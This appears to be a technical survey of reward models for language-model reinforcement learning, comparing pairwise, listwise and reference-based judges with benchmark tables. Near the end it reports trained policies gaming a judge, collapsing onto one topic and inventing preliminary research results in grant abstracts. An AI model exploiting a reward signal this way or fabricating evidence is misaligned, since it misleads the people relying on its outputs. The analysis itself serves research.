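Yu (2026) proves in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* that, in reinforcement learning from comparisons, showing the two responses in random order is enough to keep position bias from pushing the policy in a particular direction. A judge that sometimes picks the first response regardless of content then gives undeserved wins to good and bad rollouts alike, which adds noise but leaves the average update unchanged. Yu tested this in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, by making about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The average final return (the task's own score) was 262 with clean labels, 250 with errors from position bias, and 258 with errors concentrated on near-ties. It fell to 70 when the errors affected clear and close comparisons equally. Neither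 randomizing the order nor judging each pair in both orders corrects a judge that favours a property of the response itself, such as its length.

A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. RRC resolves such cycles with Kemeny aggregation, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge compares each pair eight times and prefers A to B seven times, B to C six times, and C to A five times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, fewer than any other ranking, so RRC chooses it and overrules the weakest verdict, that C beats A.

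Finding the best ranking exactly takes a lot of computation for large groups, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by accepting verdicts from the largest vote margin to the smallest and skipping any that would complete a cycle. Each rollout's reward is then α times the number of rollouts ranked below it. The method depends on repeated votes, because with a single vote per pair all three verdicts in a cycle have the same margin.

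Removing the repair lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the losses were 1.3 and 1.5 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, though all four scores fell.

### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

Other tests support PaTaRM's finding that a judge is more accurate when it reads two responses together. Zhang and colleagues attached a pairwise and a pointwise reward model to the same frozen image network. The pairwise model picked the better crop in 95 per cent of test pairs, and the pointwise model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, did so in 91 per cent. The preference pairs came from deliberately degraded videos, and comparing images is quite different from comparing explanations, so the difference may not be the same size for text.

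Yu ran a similar test with general-purpose language models. Yu gave two Gemini models 2,046 text descriptions of how simulated moon landings continued from a given moment. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, or ranked every description in a set. The table shows how often each method put two descriptions in the same order as the task's own reward, with ties counted as half right.

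| Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Ranking a set | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

The stronger model was better at ranking but worse at scoring, because its scores bunched at the extremes. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

Ties account for much of the accuracy gap between scoring and comparing. Without ties, Flash-Lite's scores ordered about 63 per cent of the remaining pairs correctly, and Flash's about 61 per cent. These figures are much closer to the accuracy of ranking, though the remaining pairs may have been easier than average. A pointwise judge with fewer ties, such as one that averages several scores, might therefore be much closer in accuracy to a comparative judge. For nearly equal outcomes, all three methods were close to guessing.

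### What RRC gained from win counts

Better comparisons don't necessarily produce better policies. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter generative judge ranked responses better than a scalar judge trained on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3, but this advantage nearly disappeared when verdict probabilities served as the reward.

RRC used the same judges but replaced the probabilities with win counts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, in groups of eight rollouts. The table shows results for policies that reasoned before answering, but the judges saw only the final answers.

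| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B judge | WildBench, 3B judge | MMLU-Redux, 3B judge | AlpacaEval2, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 27.4 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 33.2 |
| Probability of beating the greedy response | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| Wins over all pairs | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 39.4 |
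| All pairs, eight votes and cycle repair | 37.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 41.3 |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, switching from probabilities to win counts added 5.0 points on AlpacaEval2, while the earlier switch from the scalar to the generative judge added only 0.9. Win counts brought a similar gain on WildBench, a set of real user requests. WildBench scores each response separately, so the improvement isn't limited to head-to-head tests. Policies that answered without reasoning first also improved, from 28.4 to 33.1 on AlpacaEval2. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the gain was smaller, from 30.9 to 33.2.

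The results for the 8-billion-parameter judges are a little less clear. With probability rewards, the generative judge was already 2.6 points ahead of the scalar one on AlpacaEval2, so its ranking advantage had not disappeared there, although it was behind on WildBench. Switching to win counts added another 2.9 points. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. The differences between versions of RRC therefore mean little, but the gain over probability rewards appears on enough benchmarks that it is probably real.

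Win counts require more judge calls than comparisons with the greedy response, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the greedy-response method as many calls as RRC. A majority vote over repeated comparisons raised its AlpacaEval2 score to 32.8, and averaging the probabilities gave 30.1. Both are well below RRC's 36.4, so repeating the same comparison is not enough to match it.

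But these controls still compared every rollout with the same opponent, the greedy response, while all-pairs RRC compared each rollout with seven. If the judge is nearly certain of every verdict, a single opponent only separates the rollouts that beat it from those that don't, with almost no ordering within either set, whereas seven opponents can order the whole group. No control averaged the verdict probabilities over all seven opponents, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from discarding the probabilities and how much from having more opponents.

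### Do win counts reflect quality gaps?

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to margin awareness. They argue that a much better rollout beats more of the group than a slightly better one does, so it leads by more wins. But when the verdicts form a strict ranking, the difference in wins between two rollouts depends on how many others rank between them, not on how far apart they are in quality.

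In the bread example, the original scores were 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.20. The win counts 3, 2, 1 and 0 place C closer to D, which is wrong, than to A, which is only slightly better than C. GRPO converts these evenly spaced counts into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so suppresses C. With win counts, any four strictly ranked rollouts get these advantages, however close their original scores are.

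Yu proves more generally that a win rate over all pairs is a rank shifted to have a mean of zero, so changing the underlying qualities without changing their order doesn't affect it. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because every strictly ranked group of the same size has the same standard deviation.

The claim holds better if the judge is unsure about close pairs. Suppose it prefers A to B 55 per cent of the time, B to C 55 per cent and A to C 60 per cent, and always ranks D last. The expected numbers of wins are 2.15, 2.00, 1.85 and 0, which reflect the gaps between the responses quite well. But these are averages over many groups. In about three quarters of individual groups, the verdicts still form a strict ranking, with A, B and C in nearly random order, so GRPO assigns evenly spaced advantages. These errors largely average out over training, but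 they make the updates noisier.

Voting and cycle repair both remove some of this information about gaps. If the judge prefers one response in 70 per cent of single comparisons, it will prefer it in about 87 per cent of eight-vote majorities (with ties broken at random), so a modest lead looks more decisive. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, they have two wins each and D has none. Before the repair, this gives advantages of 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for D, very close to those from the original scores. The repair imposes a strict ranking, which brings back the even spacing. Yet both refinements seem to have helped RRC's policies, which suggests that a more accurate order mattered more in these runs than better information about gaps.

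Yu's control experiments support this. In four simulated tasks, policies trained on error-free comparisons did not differ significantly from policies trained by GRPO on the actual returns. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the evidence was strong enough to call the two methods equivalent only in LunarLander.

Ignoring the size of reward gaps is more dangerous when failures are rare but severe. In an example from Yu, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action averages −1.1 but wins 90 per cent of comparisons, so training on wins favours it. Ordinary GRPO also favoured the risky action in all 20 test runs, even though it used the actual rewards. Only the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation chose the safe action.

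Groups of nearly equal rollouts are a more common problem, because win counts give the judge's guesses the same weight as its confident verdicts. Yu had this problem when training a lander with comparisons from a language model. The task was to finish on the left half of the landing pad, a requirement that the built-in reward omits. In the first pilot, every episode in all five runs crashed. The descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With better descriptions, 99 per cent of the episodes that did not crash ended on the left, but only 27 per cent of all episodes were successful landings, compared with 92 per cent when the comparisons were based on the true objective. The judge's accuracy was still close to chance when two crashes were about equally bad, and most comparisons early in training were between crashes.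 The same problem would probably arise when a language model fails a hard prompt in eight similar ways.

One remedy is to count only clear wins. Zhang and colleagues generate 16 videos for each scene and compare all the pairs, but a video gets a win on a given vehicle crop only if the judge's probability that it is better is above 0.85. In the bread example, if A, B and C are too close for a clear verdict, each gets one win, for beating D, and all three get the same advantage. If all the responses in a group are about equally good, none gets a win, so the group provides no spurious signal. However, the threshold works only if the judge's probabilities reflect how clear each win is, and written reasoning tends to push them to the extremes. When Wang and colleagues trained a generative judge to label single responses, 88 per cent of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. A judge that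 can declare a tie would not need a threshold.

Fixed anchors can also show the size of the gaps between rollouts, because each rollout's score doesn't depend on the others. Suppose A and B beat all eight anchors, C beats six and D beats one. The advantages are then about 0.79, 0.79, 0.09 and −1.66, so D is penalised heavily and C is barely reinforced. But the score has a maximum, so once every rollout beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal. If rollouts have an independent 99 per cent chance of winning each comparison, this happens in just over half of groups with eight rollouts and eight anchors.

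RRC's experiments probably stopped well before this point. If AlpacaEval2 win rates followed the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy's rise from 27.4 to 41.3 per cent would mean it beat its starting version only about 65 per cent of the time. The judge used in training may have favoured it more often, but most groups should still have contained both wins and losses. A longer run could make the anchors too easy to beat, and adding more from the same source may not help much. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the gain, and that results levelled off or got slightly worse with 256.

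Generating new anchors from the improving policy would keep them competitive. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the same response would receive a lower reward as the anchors improved, which makes the training target move. This matters less under GRPO than they suggest, because any drop in reward shared by the whole group cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Replacing the anchors only occasionally would also keep them competitive, and the target would stay fixed between replacements.

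### One judge in several formats

RRC compares ways of using pairwise verdicts, but it doesn't show how well the same judge would work as a pointwise scorer. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this in RLLM. Qwen3-1.7B served as both the policy and the judge, with no training for judging. The policy was trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with eight rollouts per prompt. The call counts below assume that the judge read each set of three responses in only one order.

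| Format | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot, both orders | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

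Comparing all pairs did better than pointwise scoring on every measure. On the hard prompts, the confidence intervals extend less than a point either way, so the difference between 5.3 and 8.5 is larger than the noise in the test. The judge gave numerical scores in every format, so the all-pairs rewards, unlike RRC's win counts, could also reflect how much better one response was than another.

This doesn't establish that seeing two responses together caused the improvement. The pointwise reward was a single score, while the all-pairs reward was the average of 14. Song and colleagues had already found that averaging repeated pointwise scores improves both the judge and the policy, but RLLM's comparison has no pointwise run with averaged scores. The pivot run comes closest to matching pointwise scoring in the number of calls, with 14 against 8. It was slightly ahead of pointwise scoring on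 three measures and 3.4 points behind on the fourth. I would read the results differently if the pivot run had captured most of the all-pairs gain, but it didn't, so the number of judgements may matter at least as much as the format.

 Sets of three cost the same number of calls as all pairs and did better on hard prompts but worse on everything else.

In the same set-up, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, produced a policy with a length-controlled score of 43.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. This was close to the all-pairs result and ahead of the pointwise generative judge. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 6.0 on hard prompts and 8.4 on creative writing, well behind the all-pairs policy.

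If 56 calls per group are too many, comparing some groups fully may be better than comparing all of them sparsely. Yu found a related pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which the judge can compare attempts at many points in time. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10 per cent of the labels and kept 99 per cent of the final return, while comparing each attempt with one other attempt chosen at random at every step used about 15 per cent and kept 81 per cent. A single comparison gives each attempt only a noisy win or loss.

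### Scoring the whole group in one call

A listwise judge can compare all the rollouts without a separate call for each pair. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind. It reads a prompt, a list of responses and a principle in ordinary language, such as putting accuracy before style. It then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking.

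The judge learned from about 4,000 lists of responses, which contain 173,000 pairwise comparisons. Four large language models labeled the responses by scoring each from 1 to 5, and an algorithm extracted the rankings that most of them agreed on. During training with GRPO, the judge lost more reward for reversing two responses with very different labels than two with similar labels. It also got partial credit for scores close to the labels. The training therefore rewards correct gaps between scores as well as correct order, which win counts cannot do.

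On RABench, a benchmark from the same project that tests whether judges follow written principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly. A version trained on the same data split into pairs reached 73.2 per cent, barely above the untrained base model's 71.3 per cent. These results favour listwise training, but the pairwise version may have done badly partly because RABench consists of lists and it was trained on pairs.

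Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 safety prompts. The principle was that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than one trained on a scalar Skywork model's scores, and GPT-4.1 preferred its writing. However, the scalar model was not built to follow a written principle, so the result is better evidence for the value of explicit instructions than for that of the listwise format.

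The lander experiment is a better guide to what a single call can achieve. Ranking a whole set was almost as accurate as comparing two descriptions at a time, and one ranking of eight responses orders all 28 pairs without any cycles. The order of the descriptions still affects the ranking, however. When Yu changed it, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.87 for the stronger judge and 0.74 for the weaker one. Averaging a few rankings of the shuffled group should reduce this effect with far fewer than 56 calls, if eight long responses fit comfortably in one prompt.

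## Reward models trained to read a reference output

Comparing rollouts with one another ranks them but doesn't show whether the best one is a good answer. A reference output gives the reward model a good answer to compare them against, so the model doesn't have to infer from the prompt alone what a good answer would contain.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) introduced POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, a reward model designed for this format. It has versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each reads a single sequence containing the prompt, the reference output, the candidate response and a special reward token. POLAR is a scalar model whose output layer computes the score at the reward token. It scores one response at a time, but the same response can get very different scores with different references.

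### Pre-training on authorship

POLAR first learns to tell whether the same language model wrote two responses. Each training example takes three steps:

1. A program cuts an opening passage of up to 1,024 tokens from ordinary training text.
2. It picks two models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 checkpoints of one model. One of the two writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the other writes one, b.
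3. POLAR scores a₂ and b, both with a₁ as the reference, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores.

If r(p, reference, candidate) is the score for prompt p, the loss is

−log sigmoid( r(p, a₁, a₂) − r(p, a₁, b) )

The training loss falls as a pair of texts written by the same model scores higher than a pair written by two different models. The program has a record of which model wrote each text, so this stage needs no human judgements and can be very large. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on 3.6 trillion tokens took 912 GPUs 175 hours.

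Dou and colleagues justify this with the penalised objective that PPO maximises. If π\* is the policy that maximises it exactly, then

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

A reward thus compares the policy that training aims for with the one it starts from. The paper concludes that a reward model can measure how close a policy is to a target policy, using the reference output as a sample of the target's behaviour.

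The pre-training loss leads to something similar. A model that fitted it perfectly would score a response by the log of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is the probability that the reference's author would write the response, divided by the probability that another model from the pool would. But the denominator is based on the pool rather than the policy's starting point, and one reference provides only a little information about its author, so the argument motivates the method without proving that it gives the right reward.

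Recognising who wrote a response is also different from judging its quality. After pre-training alone, the smaller POLAR picked the better of two responses in 66.3 per cent of test comparisons. Measuring each response's similarity to the reference with an OpenAI text-embedding model gave 65.5 per cent.

### Fine-tuning on ranked triples

Fine-tuning brings in human preferences and raised that accuracy to 74.0 per cent. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts, and the best response became the reference for the other two:

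−log sigmoid( r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, worst) )

If annotators ranked the bread answers A, C and D in that order, C should score higher than D when A is the reference. The loss has the same form as in pre-training. For the larger model, this stage took only half an hour on 16 GPUs.

As a result, every candidate that POLAR scores during fine-tuning is worse than its reference, so the loss never trains it on responses better than the reference. POLAR may well penalize a response for departing from the reference even when the departure is an improvement. This would matter more as the policy's responses approached the references in quality.

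### References as rewards

To use POLAR in reinforcement learning, the trainer needs a reference for every prompt. Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million prompts and had a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 answer each one. The reward in PPO's objective changes from r(x, y) to r(x, y\*, y), where y\* is the stored reference and y is the rollout. The rest of PPO stays the same, and each rollout still takes one call to the reward model, with a longer input.

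Like those of other Bradley-Terry models, POLAR's scores have an arbitrary offset, which can differ for each combination of prompt and reference. GRPO would cancel this offset, but PPO's value model has to predict it, usually without access to the reference. Some of the offset's variation between references therefore probably adds noise to the updates.

The paper and the code repository, InternLM's *POLAR*, each include a worked example that helps illustrate what the scores measure. Both examples use the 7-billion-parameter model and the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", but the paper's reference only states the answer, while the repository's also spells out the word. The candidates' wording also differs slightly.

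| Candidate | Score with the short reference | Score with the spelled-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | −1.34 | −6.71 |
| Spelled out and correct | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Short and wrong | −9.52 | −10.82 |

Both correct answers outscore the wrong one in each column, but which correct answer scores higher depends on the reference's style. In a group of these three responses scored with the short reference, GRPO would give advantages of about 1.32, −0.21 and −1.11. Training would then discourage a correct answer because it shows its work. The choice of references therefore affects which style of answer training favors, as well as which answers count as correct. This is fine if the developer wants answers in the reference's style.

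POLAR goes beyond matching words. When the reference was a joke about the novel *Dune*, a witty summary with quite different wording scored −6.92, while a near-copy that wrongly replaced the novel's spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scored −7.71. But the gap was only about 0.8 points, and an exact copy of the reference scored much higher than either, at 0.47.

### Results on 20 benchmarks

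Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and averaged their scores on 20 benchmarks. The table compares POLAR with the two strongest of the five other reward models they tested: the scalar Skywork-27B and the much larger WorldPM-72B, which was trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums.

| Policy | Before training | Skywork-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
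| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 58.34 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.44 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 57.84 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 66.64 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Even the smaller POLAR did better than a reward model 40 times its size with all four policies. The gains varied by benchmark. With InternLM3-8B as the policy and POLAR-7B as the reward model, about half of the improvement in the average score came from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks rose by only about 2 points each.

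A later run in the repository shows the same pattern. InternLM trained Qwen3-8B, a stronger policy that reasons before answering, with POLAR and a public data set of distilled answers. Scores rose from 58.4 to 72.1 on WildBench and from 83.7 to 93.0 on the MBPP programming test, but only from 75.5 to 75.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The repository gives no results for another reward model on the same data.

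These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reference. The other reward models scored rollouts without references, because adding references to their prompts made the trained policies worse. POLAR also differed from them in its pre-training and preference data, and it had access to 1.25 million answers from stronger models.

### What the reference adds

Dou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the format with an ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time. They trained InternLM3-8B with three kinds of reward model at each size. The policy averaged 56.49 before training.

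| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| No pre-training, with reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| POLAR, with both | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Here "no pre-training" means without the authorship stage. The model still started from an ordinary pre-trained language model. The reference added 1.85 points at the smaller size and 1.03 at the larger one, while the authorship stage added 3.15 and 2.42. The reference therefore accounted for 37 per cent of the combined gain for the smaller reward model and 30 per cent for the larger. The gains in points for each type of task are as follows.

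| Task group | Reference, 1.8B | Reference, 7B | Pre-training, 1.8B | Pre-training, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks (5 benchmarks) | 2.70 | 0.07 | 7.13 | 6.21 |
| Instruction following (2) | 4.40 | −0.05 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Coding (2) | 1.47 | 2.25 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| General reasoning (6) | 0.34 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.36 |
| Mathematics (2) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| Knowledge (3) | 2.68 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

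For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reference helped only on tasks with definite answers, and pre-training provided nearly all of the gain on open-ended ones. A larger reward model may already be able to recognize a good open-ended answer and need the reference only for facts. The smaller model's results are consistent with this, since the reference also helped it with general tasks and instruction following.

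The individual benchmark results make me doubt that this is a real effect of model size. The larger model's gain of 0.07 on general tasks combines gains of 4.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.3 on Arena-Hard with a loss of 7.4 on WildBench. In instruction following, scores rose by 5.3 points on one benchmark and fell by 5.4 on the other. For the smaller model, the reference raised the WildBench score by 11.2 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 5.1, the opposite of its effect on the larger model. Both benchmarks test open-ended answers, so a real effect of model size should move their scores in the same direction.

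WildBench alone accounts for the difference between the two model sizes. On the other 19 benchmarks, the reference added an average of 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. Leaving out a benchmark after seeing its result is not a fair test, but it shows how little evidence there is that the reference matters less for a larger reward model. Dou and colleagues averaged their results over several random seeds but give no error bars.

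Knowledge scores improved most consistently, with gains on all three benchmarks at both sizes. The largest changes were on MMMLU-Lite, which tests knowledge in 15 languages. Training with the smaller reference-free model lowered the policy's score from 43.6 to 41.9, whereas training with a reference raised it to 48.2. Similarly, in the main experiment, the other five reward models lowered Qwen2.5-32B's MMMLU-Lite score from 60.4 to between 45.7 and 54.3, while POLAR-7B raised it to 64.8. Including a good answer in the input may keep the reward model from rewarding behavior that damages the policy's other abilities.

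The choice of training pairs may limit what the ablation can show about the input format. The reference-free model started from the same language model as the others and trained with the same settings and, according to the appendix, on "the same preference pairs". In POLAR's loss, the pair consists of the second-best and worst responses, with the best as the reference. If the reference-free model trained only on those pairs, it was never given the best response to any prompt. The appendix doesn't specify whether it also trained on pairs that included the best response. A stronger control would train the reference-free model on all three pairs from each ranking, so that both models trained on the same texts.

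The reference also brings new information into reinforcement learning. Only one of the two policies learned from scores based partly on answers by GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek's models. This is a legitimate advantage of the format, but it depends on developers having good references. The gain of 1 to 2 points therefore measures the combined effect of the format and strong references.

No version of POLAR had authorship pre-training but scores without a reference, because the authorship loss needs two responses. Pre-training may have helped partly by teaching the model how to use a reference, and in the ablation all of that gain would count as an effect of pre-training. Pre-training had a substantial effect on the trained policies even though it hardly changed accuracy on preference tests.

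### Training the policy directly on the references

A developer with this many good answers could skip the reward model and train the policy to reproduce them. Dou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three policies on the same prompts and references with the ordinary text-prediction loss.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuned on the references | Reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
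| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

InternLM3-8B's average score did not change after fine-tuning because large gains on some benchmarks offset large losses on others. Fine-tuning raised AlpacaEval from 51.8 to 57.4 and DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 82.8 to 87.1. But it lowered the MATH-500 mathematics score from 76.0 to 71.0 and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 77.6 to 68.2. With POLAR, MATH-500 rose to 78.4 and BBH stayed about the same.

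A likely reason is that fine-tuning makes the policy imitate every token of an answer that another model wrote, including habits that don't suit it. The four models that supplied the references also write in different styles. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on its own responses. However, all three policies scored higher on DROP and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after fine-tuning than after training with POLAR.

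The control rules out the simplest explanation of POLAR's results, that the references would have helped just as much without a reward model. It doesn't show that the reward model has to read them. A developer could fine-tune the policy on the references and then use a reference-free reward model for reinforcement learning, which might recover some of the difference.

References also cost money, especially if people write them. Dou and colleagues report early signs that POLAR can still give higher scores to correct responses when the reference answers a different prompt that calls for similar reasoning. They had not yet tested this systematically, but if further tests confirm it, one reference could serve many prompts.

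### Judges that learn from references without reading them

POLAR receives its target through its input, so a developer can change the target by changing the reference. A judge can instead learn the target during training and then score each rollout without a reference. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's examples. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method known as GAIL. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's:

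1. The policy acts in its environment.
2. The discriminator trains on the policy's actions and the expert's, together with the situations in which they occurred.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

The cycle then repeats. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert, the reward is −ln(1 − D), which *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) also uses. Ho and Ermon's discriminator instead output the probability that the sample came from the learner, but most modern code reverses this, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. In theory, with a perfect discriminator, the policy does best by matching how often the expert takes each action in each situation.

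Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks and compared it with behavioural cloning, the counterpart of fine-tuning a language model on references. In teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simpler arm-control task, cloning needed fewer examples than GAIL. GAIL needed far more interaction with the environment than cloning did, about as much as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

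*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) applies the same idea to language models that reason before answering. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge reads a prompt and one final answer, without the policy's reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A is the rollout's reward, which GRPO uses to update the policy. The judge keeps training on the references and the policy's latest answers. RAL skips some of the judge's updates if its accuracy gets too high, because a judge that recognises every generated answer with near certainty provides little signal.

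RAL's judge scores outputs pointwise, and the references affect the reward only through what the judge has learned. Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, and used the verifier only to measure results. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target, and deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure.

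| Task and policy size | RL with the verifier | Fine-tuning on the references | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8 | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Target number in code, 1.7B | 85.8 | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formula, 8B | 67.9 | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier within the margin of error on the first two tasks and beat it by nearly 14 points on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge provides a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, because it can score a near miss higher than a wild guess, while the verifier can't. They trained the RAL runs for longer than the verifier runs and took each run's best score on the held-out problems, so part of the difference may come from extra training.

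Fine-tuning on the references almost completely failed at multiplication, probably because the references contain only the product and the policy had to produce it without working through the steps. But fine-tuning was clearly the best method for molecular formulas. As with GAIL, the advantage over direct imitation depends on the task.

The size of the judge matters so much partly because it has no reference to read. If its input included the correct product, a small judge could compare the two numbers. RAL's judge has only the question to check a product against, and it writes no reasoning, so it needs to learn a good deal about multiplication. For the coding task, the judge that matched the verifier had almost 20 times as many parameters as the policy. The developer can discard the judge after training, but until then it adds greatly to the cost.

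Bou and colleagues also trained a policy with a judge that did read a reference. The policy's task was to write a scientific abstract on any subject, and the references were 5,000 biomedical abstracts. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights, received a generated abstract and a real one and had to pick the real one. Its prompt stated that the real abstracts were biomedical. The policy earned 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic outside the biomedical domain.

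RAL's 14-billion-parameter judge led the policy to write almost only biomedical abstracts, though on varied subjects, and neither model's prompt mentioned the domain. The judge could learn to reject a formula once the policy overused it, whereas Haiku kept rewarding the same formula. This is strong evidence that a reference in the input doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but weaker evidence against reading references in general, because the judges also differed in their base model and in whether they gave a graded reward. Haiku's reference was also a random abstract, whereas POLAR's references answer the same specific prompt as the output being scored.

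A judge that reads references can also keep learning. Bou and colleagues describe an earlier method, RARO, in which the judge compares a reference with a generated answer and may declare a tie. RARO's reported accuracy was lower than that of training with a verifier. But RARO used one model as both policy and judge, so we can't tell from this result whether reading the reference helped.

RAL's most ambitious test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. A 32-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to identify the generated one. Five language models chose wrongly 35 per cent of the time on average when the trained policy had written the abstract, compared with at most 4 per cent for abstracts by the untrained policy, a fine-tuned one and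 three frontier models. Human experts were wrong 55 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But they were also wrong 44 per cent of the time with the untrained policy, and with a margin of error of 9 points, the improvement could be due to chance.

Real grant proposals often cite preliminary results, so the policy trained to write grant abstracts invented some, including a successful treatment of kidney injury in mice. The judge could check them only against the title. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving the policy and the judge real research results, which would put evidence back into the judge's input.

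## Supplying a reference output at scoring time

POLAR learned to use references in a long and costly training run. A cheaper option is to add a reference output to the prompt of a reward model trained without references. Any existing model will accept the longer prompt and return a score, but the score may not reflect the comparison the developer intended.

### Scalar models given a reference

Dou and colleagues tried this with two scalar models, Skywork-27B and InternLM2-Reward-20B, on a preference test. As in POLAR's fine-tuning, the best of three ranked responses served as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-best above the worst. The table shows the percentage of correct choices overall and in seven of the 12 categories.

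| Category | Skywork, no reference | Skywork, with reference | InternLM2, no reference | InternLM2, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.9 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Multilingual | 76.9 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Language-processing tasks | 71.3 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 67.8 |
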